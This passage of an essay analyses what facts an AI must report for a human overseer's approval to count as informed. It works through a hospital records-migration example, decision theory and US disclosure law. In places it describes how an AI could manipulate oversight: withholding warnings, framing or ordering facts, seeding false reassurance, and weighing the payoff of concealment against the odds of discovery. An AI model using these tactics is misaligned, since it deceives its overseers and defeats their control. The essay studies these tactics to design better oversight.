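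Suppose the AI's file in the records example also contains photographs of a patient at another hospital who was given the wrong drug after a failed migration. The overseer already knew that such things happen and had allowed for them in the −50 for a corrupt backup. The photographs don't alter the 0.1 chance of corruption. But after seeing them the overseer feels the loss as −100, and finishing is now worth

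0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = 9 − 10 = −1.

The photographs make the overseer halt, so the causal criterion counts them as relevant, and an honest report that left them out fails the test. The AI must also supply a different set of pictures, say of doctors struggling with two half-complete systems, if those would push a hesitant overseer into approving. A rule meant to prevent manipulation therefore requires the AI to upset people whenever doing so would change their decision.

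Brandt's best reply relies on the word "repeatedly". A revulsion that wears off with repetition, as medical students' does after their first weeks of anatomy, is not what the informed person would feel in the end. In the hospital case, this would mean giving the overseer a night before deciding. That helps with shocks that fade, but not with a person who never gets over the pictures, or with a migration that someone has to stop or finish tonight.

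A defender of the full-information test can give another reply, which Brandt could not. Brandt wanted to criticise desires, so he had to let information change them. V holds the overseer's values fixed, so one could count a fact only if it would change the verdict by changing what the overseer believes. This rule would exclude the photographs, which don't change any probability, but include a warning that doubles the overseer's estimate of the chance of corruption.

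I think this is the right repair for many cases, but

 it has a cost. Sometimes the −50 is itself a failure of imagination. An overseer who has never pictured a doctor prescribing penicillin because the allergy record is missing may have set the figure too low, and the photographs would correct it. Vividness was in Brandt's definition for just this reason. Whether the pictures correct the figure or distort it depends on how bad the loss really is, and the overseer's reaction can't settle that.

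Shemmer suggests a constraint that would help here. The informed self should give only advice it could justify, at least to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. A senior nurse might agree that the overseer had underrated a missing allergy record, but might not agree that a photograph from another hospital makes the omission twice as bad. But under this constraint, a fact now counts only if it moves someone in a way that a sensible third party could defend.

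### More than one informed verdict

The argument so far assumes that a given set of facts yields one verdict, which Velleman (1988) denies in *Brandt's Definition of Good*. A person can take in the same fact in words or in pictures, under one description or another, and what they want can change with the form. An instruction to represent the facts "vividly" does not select one form. Don Loeb made a similar point in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995). In effect, V depends on the presentation as well as the facts F, so V(F, r) can differ from V(F, s) for two presentations r and s.

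An AI can tell the hospital's overseer that one in ten backups like this one is corrupt, or that nine in ten are sound. An overseer who strictly calculates gets +4 either way, but a human overseer may well halt on hearing the first and approve on hearing the second. Order matters too, because people who have formed a tentative preference tend to read later information in its favour. An AI that presents the risks before the benefits might get a different answer from one that does the reverse, even if both disclose every fact. If so, there is no single "verdict on all relevant facts", and the AI can choose which verdict to call the informed one.

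Sobel has probably the best reply, though he developed it to answer the charge that theorists rig their idealisations. He compares the theory to a careful ice-cream tasting. The organisers have people cleanse their palates between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry for each, and vary the order. They can do this without knowing which flavour will win, because the aim is to give an accurate impression of each one. A hospital could likewise, without knowing whether the migration should go ahead, require the AI to state risks both ways round, put the case for and against in random order, and avoid using pictures for only one side.

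The comparison with tasting is limited because a taster can rinse and start again, while an overseer who has heard the bad news first cannot go back and hear it second. Two overseers could each hear the news in a different order, but they might have disagreed anyway. In earlier work, Sobel raised a harder version of the problem. He argued that nobody could sample every first kiss open to them, since after one, the rest would no longer be first kisses. He grants that serious criticisms of the informed-desire theories remain unanswered.

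In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) distinguishes ideal preferences, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited ability to reason, from informed preferences, which a person can form with accurate information and considered judgement. He defends only the second kind. Informed preferences can be incomplete and partly inconsistent, and the amount of information they require may vary with the person and the choice. This suggests a modest rule for oversight, that a verdict counts as informed if the overseer would reach it under every accurate presentation of the facts. If the verdict would change with the presentation, the overseer has no informed verdict.

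At a 0.1 chance of corruption, the overseer halts only if the loss feels worse than −90, which is 1.8 times the original −50. At a chance of 0.01, the loss has to feel worse than −990, nearly twenty times the original. Presentation is therefore unlikely to decide lopsided cases, so the objection applies mainly to close ones, where an AI can unfortunately get its way by rewording a sentence.

Someone still has to decide which presentations are accurate enough to count. Fumagalli reports that the economists Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden criticize the notion of complete information as "inescapably normative". *On the limits of idealized values* makes the related point that our hypothetical selves cannot tell us what to value unless we choose to let them. If several informed versions of the overseer disagree, the hospital has to decide which to listen to, and should do so before the AI makes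 its request.

### Material evidence in criminal trials

American criminal law has used a version of the causal criterion for four decades. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors violate a defendant's right to due process if they withhold favourable evidence that is material to guilt or punishment. Since *United States v. Bagley* (1985), undisclosed evidence has counted as material if there is a reasonable probability that the result would have been different if the prosecution had disclosed it. That probability need not be more than 50%, but it must be large enough to undermine confidence in the outcome.

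Hughes Bagley's lawyer asked whether the government had made any deals with its witnesses. The prosecution produced statements in which its two main witnesses said they had received no promises of reward, but both had signed contracts under which a federal agency would pay them for information. The judge, sitting without a jury, convicted Bagley on drug charges and acquitted him on firearms charges. When the contracts came to light, the trial court found that knowing about them would not have changed its verdict. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the court of appeals, which overturned the conviction.

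So a higher court did not treat the decision-maker's report of its own informed verdict as final. *Bagley* took its wording from *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), a case about incompetent defence lawyers, in which the Supreme Court told judges to assume a conscientious decision-maker and ignore the quirks of the actual one. That departs from Brandt. It also gives the law an answer to Piper, because under this test a juror who would convict on any evidence does not make all evidence immaterial.

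*Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) added that courts must weigh the undisclosed evidence as a whole. A Louisiana jury had convicted Curtis Kyles of murder and sentenced him to death. The prosecution had not disclosed early eyewitness statements that matched him poorly, inconsistent statements by an informant who might himself have been a suspect, or a police list of cars at the scene that didn't include his. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Prosecutors dropped the charges after three more trials ended in deadlocked juries. Even jurors who heard the evidence couldn't agree, so there was no single verdict that "the informed jury" would have reached. This may be why a test phrased in probabilities suits the law better than one that demands a definite answer.

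The records example shows why the facts have to be weighed together. The odds that the backup is corrupt are 1 to 9, and the overseer halts if they rise above 1 to 5. Suppose the AI knows of two independent warning signs, each multiplying the odds by 1.5. Either one alone raises the odds to 1 to 6, a chance of about 0.14, and the overseer still approves. Together they raise the odds to 1 to 4, a chance of 0.2, and the overseer halts. An AI that checks the facts one at a time will find neither relevant and disclose nothing.

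Checking facts one at a time can also produce false alarms. Suppose a log shows errors that would raise the chance of corruption to 0.2, but a fault in the logging tool fully explains them. Only the errors would change the verdict on their own, so only they count as relevant. An overseer who is told only about the errors halts a job that they would have approved if they had also known about the fault. To avoid this, the AI has to work out the verdict from everything it knows and then look for a smaller set of facts that gives the same result. The criterion therefore shortens the overseer's reading only after somebody has worked out the verdict it was meant to find.

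The party holding the evidence has to make that calculation. An appeal court reviews a finished trial, but a prosecutor must decide what to disclose before the trial begins, without knowing the defence's case or how the witnesses will perform. Because the duty to disclose depends on how the evidence would affect the verdict, the prosecutor has to predict the verdict to know whether the duty applies. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Bagley*, called this an impossible task and warned that the standard invites prosecutors "to gamble, to play the odds". He would have required them to disclose all evidence that might reasonably be considered favourable to the defendant. In *United States v. Olsen* (2013), Judge Alex Kozinski, also dissenting, complained that lenient rulings on materiality encourage prosecutors to hide evidence when a case is close.

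The majority in *Kyles* accepted that the standard leaves prosecutors some discretion, but replied that a prosecutor worried about coming too close to violating it will disclose. That works for a prosecutor who fears being caught. Suppose an AI gains 1 from approval, and disclosing the disk warnings would cut its chance of approval from 95% to 65%. Withholding them is then worth 0.3 to the AI. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the penalty must exceed 3, three times the value of approval, to make disclosure the better choice. A sincere AI has a different problem, because it needs a detailed model of what would change its overseer's mind. A manipulator needs the same model, and the overseer can't easily tell how the AI is using it.

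Some courts and professional bodies no longer ask prosecutors to predict whether evidence would change the verdict. In *United States v. Safavian* (2005), a federal trial judge held that the government must disclose favourable evidence before trial without trying to guess whether it will affect the outcome. The American Bar Association reads its ethics rule for prosecutors in a similar way. Under this approach, materiality matters only afterwards, when a court decides whether an omission was serious enough to overturn a conviction.

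A hospital could divide the work the same way. The AI would report everything that counts against finishing the migration, even if it expected the overseer to care little, and a reviewer could later check whether anything it left out might have changed the verdict. The AI wouldn't have to predict its overseer's reactions, but the list could be very long. Thousands of lines in the disk logs may count very slightly against the backup, and the AI would need some way to decide which are worth the overseer's time.

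## Measuring relevance by the value of information

Decision theory offers a way to rank a long list of facts. The value-of-information criterion counts a fact as relevant if learning it raises the expected value of the overseer's decision. The value of a piece of information is the expected value of the best choice after learning it, minus the expected value of the best choice without it. Suppose a source E, such as a test of the backup, can give various results e, and each action a open to the overseer has a utility u(a). Then

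VoI(E) = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ 𝔼[u(a) | e] − maxₐ 𝔼[u(a)].

In the first term, the overseer picks the best action for each result, and the formula weights each result by its probability. In the second term, the overseer picks one action without seeing any result.

In the records example, the second term is 4, the expected value of finishing with a 0.1 chance of corruption. A perfect check would let the overseer finish in the 90% of cases where the backup is sound and halt in the rest, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The check is therefore worth 9 − 4 = 5.

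Most evidence is weaker than that. Suppose the system shows a warning in half of corrupt cases and in a tenth of sound ones. The four possible situations have these probabilities:

| | Corrupt | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| No warning | 0.05 | 0.81 |

If the warning appears, finishing would add 0.09 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.6 to the expected value, so the overseer halts and gets 0. If it doesn't appear, finishing adds 0.81 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 5.6. Access to the warning raises the expected value from 4 to 5.6, so it is worth 1.6.

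A fact that never changes the best choice is worth 0. For example, one of the weak signs from the previous section raises the chance of corruption only to 0.14. The overseer finishes whether or not that sign appears, so it is worth 0 by itself. A redundant observation, as Garber and colleagues define it, is also worth 0, whatever the utilities.

This criterion overlaps with the causal one. According to *Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value* (1997), free information has positive value if and only if at least one possible result could change the choice. But the formula assumes a chooser who calculates correctly with fixed utilities. The photographs of the injured patient give no information about this backup, so they are worth 0 even if they would make a real overseer halt. The warning is still worth 1.6 even if the real overseer approves everything. By replacing the actual overseer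 with an ideal one, the criterion avoids both of the main objections to Brandt's version.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar result in an unpublished note in the 1920s, Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved a version in 1954.

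The proof is short. The expected value of an action is the average of its expected values under the possible results, so the theorem says that

Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ 𝔼[u(a) | e] ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · 𝔼[u(a) | e].

The two sides differ only in whether the overseer chooses before or after seeing the result. On the left, the overseer takes the best action for each result, and so does at least as well under every result as with the single action that is best on the right. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise total net income. The government does at least as well by choosing the best tax regime for each state as by imposing one regime on the whole country.

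The theorem needs several assumptions, and an overseer can't take all of them for granted. "Free" means that looking uses up nothing, including time and other opportunities. Looking must also leave the facts unchanged. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. Similarly, a hospital that reads every sector of a failing disk to see whether it still works could cause the disk to fail.

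The decider must also expect to revise their probabilities correctly and then choose the best action. Skyrms's counterexample is a compulsive loser who understands the evidence perfectly but then picks the worst option. More realistically, an overseer who knows that any bad news will cause a panic may be right to avoid minor bad news.

The theorem also depends on the theory of choice. Skyrms shows that it fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an action by what it is evidence for as well as by what it causes. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with a visible $1,000. An experimenter has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if a test predicted that you would take it alone. An evidential decision theorist would refuse a free look inside, because after looking they would take the $1,000 as well whatever they saw, and taking both is evidence that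 the closed box is empty.

Ahmed and Salow think the theorem can fail even without such a predictor, because people can't always tell exactly what they have learned. Their example is a clock with one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. A glance tells you the position only to within one place, so if the hand is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, but the true position is odd. You can buy a bet on odd or on even for 60 cents, and a winning bet pays $1. Without looking, you would buy neither. After looking, you always give the wrong answer a probability of 2/3, so you buy the losing bet. The example depends on a disputed account of perception, since some philosophers hold that you can always tell what your evidence is. Schwarz nevertheless calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*.

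Ordinary oversight mostly satisfies these assumptions, except the one about cost. The theorem therefore gives the overseer a good reason to want the AI's evidence, but it doesn't justify leaving any of it out.

### Facts that matter only together

Suppose the hospital computed one checksum (a short code derived from a file's contents) before the backup and another afterwards, and the backup is corrupt exactly when the two differ. For simplicity, let each checksum be 0 or 1. The first is equally likely to be either, and the second matches it 90% of the time. An overseer who learns only one checksum still puts the chance of corruption at 0.1, whichever value it has, so either checksum alone is worth 0. An overseer who learns both knows whether the backup is corrupt, as with the perfect check, so the pair is worth 5.

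*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with the same structure and suggests dividing the credit by the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what a fact adds over all the orders in which the facts could arrive. The first checksum to arrive adds 0 and the second adds 5, so each gets 2.5. The paper also gives a quicker method, which repeatedly picks the fact that adds most to those already chosen. That method ranks facts correctly only if no fact becomes more valuable when others are known, but each checksum becomes more valuable when the other is known.

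Even the Shapley value isn't enough for an AI to decide whether to report a given checksum. Reporting it is worth 5 if the overseer already has the other checksum and 0 if they will never see the other one. The AI must therefore evaluate whole reports, and even 30 facts allow more than a billion possible reports.

### Whose probabilities

The warning would have no value to an overseer who thinks the chance of corruption is 0.001. It is five times as likely in corrupt cases as in sound ones, so it raises this overseer's estimate to about 0.005. Finishing is still worth about 9.7, so the overseer would let the AI finish with or without the warning. An AI that used this overseer's probabilities could therefore leave the warning out. Only evidence about forty times as strong would make this overseer halt.

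A manipulative AI could exploit this by first convincing the overseer that backups almost never fail. Every moderate warning would then have a value of 0, and the AI could withhold them all while correctly applying the criterion. The early reassurance therefore needs scrutiny. A hospital could prevent this manipulation by setting the starting probabilities itself, for example from its record of past migrations.

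Using the AI's probabilities instead creates a different problem, because they can give a warning a negative value. Suppose the warning has appeared, but the AI has examined the files and is 99% sure the backup is sound. By its estimate, finishing is worth 10 − 60 × 0.01 = 9.4. Telling the overseer only about the warning would make them halt and lose that value, so the AI would estimate the warning's value at −9.4. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which concerns the value a person should expect information to have before learning it. If the AI is overconfident, the warning was the overseer's best chance of finding out. If it is right, it should report its file checks along with the warning.

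The AI often already knows the result when it decides whether to report the source. Guo and colleagues' second measure fits this case because it values a particular result instead of averaging over all of them. Once the warning has appeared, the chance of corruption is 0.05/0.14, or about 0.36. Finishing is then worth about −11.4, so an overseer who would otherwise finish gains about 11.4 from being told. If no warning has appeared, the report doesn't change the overseer's decision and is worth 0. Weighting these two values by their probabilities gives 0.14 × 11.4 ≈ 1.6, as before.

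An AI could follow this measure by speaking only when a warning appears. An overseer who knew this policy could then take the AI's silence to mean that there was no warning. A hospital should decide in advance which sources the AI must report on, so that the AI's view of a particular result doesn't affect whether the overseer hears about it.

### Whose utilities

The −50 for a corrupt backup has an even larger effect. If someone changes that figure and nothing else, the warning's value changes as follows:

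| Utility of finishing with a corrupt backup | Choice without the warning | Value of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | Finish | 0 |
| −50 | Finish | 1.6 |
| −90 | Either | 3.6 |
| −130 | Halt | 1.6 |
| −200 | Halt | 0 |

The warning has positive value only for losses between 18 and 162, because only then can it change which choice is better. With a loss of 10, finishing is better even after a warning, and with a loss of 200, halting is better even without one. The warning is most valuable to an overseer who would otherwise be indifferent between finishing and halting.

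A verdict can enter the filter through the value assigned to the loss, without anyone saying that the job should go ahead. A manager who wants the migration finished could set the loss at −10, perhaps by counting only the cost of restoring files and ignoring the patients. The warning would then drop off the list of relevant facts, and the overseer would approve without hearing it. The informed verdict would match the actual one, so the AI would pass the full-information test. Someone who wanted to stop the project could bias the filter the other way by setting the loss at −200. The criterion doesn't require anyone to know the right verdict beforehand, but its inputs include nearly everything that determines one.

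The mathematician David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that people can sometimes compare sources without agreeing on utilities. In his ordering, one source is at least as informative as another if a person who had only the first could imitate the second by adding random noise. Blackwell proved that this condition holds exactly when the first source is worth at least as much as the second in every decision problem. Someone with the results of the perfect check could imitate the warning by raising an alarm for a randomly chosen half of the corrupt backups and tenth of the sound ones, so the perfect check is worth at least as much as the warning in every row of the table.

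Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. For example, a more sensitive warning might appear in 95% of corrupt cases but also in 40% of sound ones. With a loss of 50, it is worth 1.15, less than the original warning's 1.6. With a loss of 90, it is worth 4.95, more than the original's 3.6. A more cautious overseer tolerates the false alarms because missing a corrupt backup would be worse. Neither warning can be reproduced from the other, so the hospital has to decide how bad a corrupt backup would be before choosing between them.

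Still, Blackwell's ordering can sometimes settle a practical question. Guo and colleagues compared five AI models that detect heart problems in chest X-rays, where doctors may disagree about how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. They calculated each model's value for a range of simple payoff functions that together represent all the others. One model had the highest value on every function and another had the lowest, so a hospital could choose the first without settling the doctors' disagreement. But the ordering always ranks a larger set of facts at least as high as any part of it, so it can't by itself justify giving the overseer less to read.

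A related precaution is to keep utilities out of the AI's reports. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues that, ignoring the effort of using the tool, building preferences into a model's training can lose information the decision-maker could have used and never adds any. An AI that marks the backup "acceptable" has already applied somebody's figure for the loss. If it instead reports a 0.36 chance of corruption, each overseer can judge the backup using their own figure.

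Values enter through the choice of which facts to use as well as the choice of utilities. Schurz's *The requirement of total evidence* discusses a conflict between the rule that one should use all one's evidence and demands for non-discrimination, for example over information about an applicant's sex. People may judge that a fact should not influence a decision even if it improves predictions. The value-of-information formula can't represent that judgment unless someone adds it to the utilities or removes the fact from the sources.

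### The cost of attention

Good recommended gathering evidence "provided that the cost is negligible", but reading takes time, which is a reason to stop gathering it. If C is the value of the time the overseer would spend on a source, the AI should report the source when it is worth more than C. Suppose each minute is worth 0.2, in the same units as the rest of the example. A warning worth 1.6 that takes five minutes to understand uses time worth 1, so the AI should report it. A perfect check worth 5 whose results take half an hour to follow uses time worth 6, so the overseer is better off without it. The same check would be well worth having if its results were summarized in one line.

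Someone has to choose the price of a minute, just as someone has to choose the loss from a corrupt backup. At 0.4 per minute, the warning costs 2 and the AI may leave it out. The rule also has to apply to sets of facts. If each checksum takes five minutes to read, an AI that tested them one at a time would reject both, although at 0.2 per minute the pair costs 2 and is worth 5.

If an AI may interrupt only so often, the cut-off for interrupting depends on that limit. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Should I stay or should I show?* for a system that may show extra information in at most a share B of cases. The best policy ranks the cases by the value of the information and shows the information in the top share B, but never where its value is negative. With a limit of 30%, the cut-off is the value that only 30% of cases exceed, or zero if fewer than 30% have a positive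 value.

An overseer may also be responsible for several AIs at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that can search for missing information, carry on with other work or ask a human they all share. It recommends weighing each question against the attention it uses, and finds that a question's value depends on what else is waiting. The number of interruptions is a poor measure of waste, because an agent that can withdraw a question after finding the answer itself asks more often but wastes less overall. The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct and that agents never act on a guess, which favours asking and searching over continuing with the task.

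*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) subtracts one penalty when the AI asks and another when the human takes a closer look. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) instead scores a fact in a handover report by the searching it would save the next person, and counts the effort a false statement would waste. This measure is useful to a night-shift technician who has to find a failing disk, but it doesn't show whether finding the disk would change the overseer's verdict.

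### What happens when people use the information

All these calculations describe what an ideal reasoner could do with a fact. As *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes, people may misinterpret a signal or give it the wrong weight, so its actual benefit can be smaller. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. They calculated how much the best possible use of each set of judgements would improve on having no information. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value available from all the sources combined. People's unaided judgements contained about 15%, and their judgements after seeing the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, so people failed to use most of the information the AI offered.

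Measuring information by its value to an ideal reasoner can also make useful information look worthless. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) shows that someone who reasons perfectly and already has all the data behind a prediction gains nothing from an explanation derived from that data. By the same logic, once an AI has sent the overseer ten million lines of disk logs, the sentence "a disk is failing" has zero value, even though a real overseer might need it more than anything else in the report.

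One remedy is to measure what a fact adds to the information people already use. Guo and colleagues infer what people already use from their decisions, assuming that any information they use will show up in how those decisions vary. They tested the measure with 421 people who guessed house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. The two AI models were about equally accurate, but one used two features that participants saw only under meaningless names, so its estimates offered more new information. People who used that model reduced their errors by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the other model, but the difference was not statistically significant.

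Highlighting the features where the AI had the most to add made more difference. For the model with more to add, the reduction was 6.94 points with highlights and 5.96 with no explanation. For the other model, it was 5.31 with highlights and 6.33 with no explanation. Marking facts as important seems to help when they contain something new and may do harm when they don't. Because Guo and colleagues built the difference between the models into the experiment, it shows that the measure can work but not how often real overseers and AIs differ in this way.

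*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to pick out such facts, rewarding it for finding points in a text that would improve a decision beyond an existing recommendation. In an experiment, 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. They could always read the conversation and the recommendation, so an ideal reasoner who already knew how such cases turn out would have gained nothing from the extra points. But participants, who could check the points against the text, were right 60.9% of the time with them and 49.8% without. Direct predictions from another model carried the most information in theory, but participants couldn't check them and were right only 48.2% of the time when they saw them.

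Showing people more information can lower their accuracy. Giacchetta and colleagues used records of people classifying emails as genuine or fraudulent, with and without an AI's prediction. Accuracy fell from about 79% when nobody saw the prediction to 76% when everybody did. On a task with noisy images, the AI's help raised accuracy from about 77% to 85%. A policy that showed help only where it estimated that help would improve people's decisions reached about 81% on emails and 86% on images. On the emails, a simpler policy that showed help whenever a case looked difficult never did better than showing none, because people don't necessarily use help well on hard cases.

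None of this refutes Good's theorem, since these participants didn't process the information perfectly. The timing of help can matter too. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) studies advice that arrives before people do their own research, which takes effort. Earlier work found that such advice can't make decisions worse in one simple model, but that result need not hold in others, because advice changes what people go on to find out for themselves. For example, an overseer who hears "0.1" first may never open the logs.

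Who asks for the information also seems to matter. In two further studies with 545 people, Giacchetta and colleagues let some participants request the AI's help and had the policy choose for others. The policy did better on images, with 80% accuracy against 77%, but no better on emails. On the emails, people followed the AI's advice 96% of the time when they had asked for it and 85% when they hadn't. The studies weren't designed to show whether this difference caused the policy's result on emails, but they suggest that a fact can be less useful when the AI provides it unasked.

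To estimate value in this practical sense, Giacchetta and colleagues needed many cases with known answers and people's decisions with and without help. A hospital that moves its records once a decade has no such data, and it most needs to learn from rare cases. Guo, Hartline and their co-authors discard infrequent signals to make their estimates more stable, and acknowledge that this can remove rare findings that matter to experts. Under this approach, the overseer might never see a sign of corrupted records that had appeared only twice before.

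## Counting facts that are reasons, and the charge of circularity

An overseer may have good grounds for wanting to hear about a risk that would not change the decision. Under the reasons criterion, such a risk can be relevant, because a fact is relevant if it counts for or against the proposed action, whatever its effect on the person who hears it. This corrects the causal criterion, which leaves out some relevant facts and includes some irrelevant ones. Liver disease is a reason for Piper's drinker to stop drinking even though it doesn't move him, and the workings of digestion are no reason to skip dinner even if they put Gibbard's diner off his food.

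In the hospital case, a failing disk counts against finishing the migration even if the overseer approves everything. The photographs of the injured patient aren't evidence about this backup, so the AI can leave them out. The two weak warning signs both count, so the AI doesn't have to work out whether together they would change the verdict. The fault in the logging tool also counts, because it means the log errors are no longer evidence of a problem.

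The criterion alone doesn't catch an AI that exploits an overseer who approves everything, because the overseer's actual and informed verdicts still match. But it lets the hospital say that this overseer had a reason to halt and ignored it, which Brandt's definition did not allow. The hospital can also require the AI to report the reasons against its own proposal, however the overseer is likely to react.

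### The circularity argument

The price is that someone has to judge what counts as a reason, which is the kind of judgement Brandt wanted to avoid. Critics can turn this into an argument that the full-information test is circular:

1. To use the reasons criterion, someone must say which facts count for or against the proposed action.
2. Nobody can say this without standards of what matters.
3. Together with the facts, those standards largely fix the verdict that an informed overseer would reach.
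4. Whoever applies the criterion has therefore largely chosen the informed verdict before the overseer hears anything.
5. So the test returns the standards that went into it, and an AI passes if the overseer happens to agree with the people who wrote the filter.

Suppose three departments of the hospital each write a filter for the records example, and everything they pass on is true. The overseer can finish the migration now, finish it at 4 a.m. or halt it for good, and knows at the start only that finishing is worth 4 and halting is worth 0. The patient safety office passes on a disk warning that raises the chance of corruption to 0.2, which lowers the value of finishing to −2. The finance department reports that the contractor charges 1 for waiting until 4 a.m. and 4 for cancelling. The managers responsible for continuity of service report that finishing now would take the records offline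 while the emergency department is full, which would lower its value by 5, but that the department will be quiet by 4 a.m.

| Filter | Finish now | Finish at 4 a.m. | Halt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient safety | −2 | −2 | 0 | Halt |
| Cost | 4 | 3 | −4 | Finish now |
| Continuity of service | −1 | 4 | 0 | Finish at 4 a.m. |
| All three | −7 | −3 | −4 | Finish at 4 a.m. |

The overseer has the same values in every row and calculates correctly, but each department's filter produces a different verdict. An overseer who had heard none of these facts would have let the AI finish now. That approval passes the full-information test under finance's filter but fails under the other two, so an AI that wanted to finish now would benefit from adopting finance's filter.

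### Why idealise?

In *Why idealize?*, the philosopher David Enoch (2005) raises a more basic difficulty for theories of informed desire. He considers someone who tells the time by a watch and keeps its battery charged because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and a flat battery would do no harm. According to Enoch, theories of informed desire face a similar choice. If information helps a person's desires track what is independently good, then the theory rests on that independent good and the desires are only an instrument for tracking it. If the desires themselves make something good, it is unclear why the person should be informed first.

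The same dilemma threatens the full-information test. If the hospital informs its overseer because facts help to find the right answer about the migration, the hospital could judge the AI's influence by whether that influence led to the right answer. The overseer would then be a measuring device, which the hospital could replace with a better one. But if the verdict is right simply because the overseer gave it, an uninformed verdict would be just as right.

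One answer is that people need some way to be wrong. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) argues that if an action were wrong for you whenever you disapproved of it, nobody's moral attitudes could be mistaken, so nobody would have anything to learn by reflecting on them. Enoch accepts that informed desires are a more plausible guide than actual ones, but replies that matching the right answers is not enough to justify a theory, because many different theories could match them.

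According to Sobel, Enoch also considers the defence that people ordinarily try to learn more about an option before trusting their desire for it. Enoch thinks the best explanation of this habit is that people believe, rightly or wrongly, in a truth about value that their desires can track. He concedes that his argument does not affect a theory that openly proposes to revise ordinary thinking about value. Sobel points out that Brandt, Railton and others offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

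Sobel's own defence is that information gives people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. He also doubts that theorists rigged the idealisation to get the answers they wanted, since hardly anybody can work out what a fully informed person would want. Someone rigging a procedure would pick one with more predictable results. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's defence seems to work better for oversight than for theories of well-being. An overseer who approves the migration in the belief that the AI has checked the backup has approved something that isn't happening. That is a reason to correct the belief, whether or not the migration should go ahead. Enoch's dilemma also leaves room for another view of the verdict's purpose. Voters have the right to choose a candidate, and patients to refuse an operation, even if they choose badly. If an overseer has a right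 of this kind, the verdict neither tracks the correct answer nor creates it, and information matters because nobody can exercise the right properly without it. It is still unclear how much information, and of what kind, the right requires.

### Agreeing that a fact matters, but not how much

The circularity argument is weakest at its third step, because people can agree that a fact matters while disagreeing about how much. American federal courts rely on this. Under Rule 401 in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2011), evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make some fact more or less probable and that fact is of consequence in deciding the case. For example, a murder suspect's purchase of a revolver shortly before the shooting is relevant, though many innocent people buy revolvers. The committee that drafted the rule quoted the saying "a brick is not a wall", meaning that one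 piece of evidence need not prove anything alone.

If E is the item of evidence and H is a fact of consequence, the rule requires only that

P(H | E) ≠ P(H).

The formula contains no utilities. The warning in the previous section had no value to an overseer who put the loss from a corrupt backup at 10 or to one who put it at 200, but under Rule 401 it is relevant for both.

A single checksum is a problem because it leaves the chance of corruption at 0.1 until the overseer sees the other one. The drafters call a similar problem conditional relevance. A spoken warning helps to prove that someone knew of a danger only if that person heard it. A hospital could handle such cases by requiring the AI to report facts together with whatever makes them informative.

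The rule still needs a list of facts that are "of consequence". The drafters stress that relevance is a relation between an item of evidence and something that a party may properly prove in the case. In a murder trial, the law of murder supplies the list, so a judge can rule on relevance without first deciding whether the defendant is guilty. No statute supplies a list for an overseer of an AI. The hospital would have to write its own, which might include whether the records are intact, whether doctors can reach them and what the migration costs. Writing it takes a value judgement, but a fairly undemanding one, because the finance director and the chief nurse could agree on the list while still disagreeing about the migration.

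Rule 403 separately allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion, wasted time and needless repetition substantially outweigh its value as proof. The drafters explain unfair prejudice as an undue tendency to suggest a decision on an improper basis, often an emotional one. A judge would probably exclude the photographs from the other hospital, because they are highly emotional and provide almost no evidence about this backup. The judge would also exclude most of the ten million log lines as needlessly repetitive.

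Deciding what to exclude requires a judgement of weight, so some of the disagreement that Rule 401 avoids returns under Rule 403. But Rule 403 limits the effect of that disagreement by letting evidence in unless its dangers *substantially* outweigh its value. It also leaves the decision to a judge, whereas an AI that writes its own report would decide whether to admit its own evidence.

### A filter broader than any one view

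A hospital can also avoid choosing between its departments' filters by passing on every fact that at least one reasonable view counts as a reason. In the last row of the table, an overseer given all these facts finishes the job at 4 a.m., whereas the safety office's filter would have led the overseer to halt it and finance's filter to finish it at once.

The broad filter also leaves the verdict open. With all the facts in hand, an overseer who puts the loss from a corrupt backup at L values finishing at 4 a.m. at

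0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × L − 1 = 7 − 0.2L,

and halting at −4. Finishing is better if L is below 55. The overseer in the table uses 50 and finishes, but a colleague who uses 60 would halt. Both have the same facts and the test gives them different informed verdicts, so the filter can't have fixed the verdict in advance. Whoever wrote it had to decide that losing records matters, but not whether the loss is worth 50 or 60.

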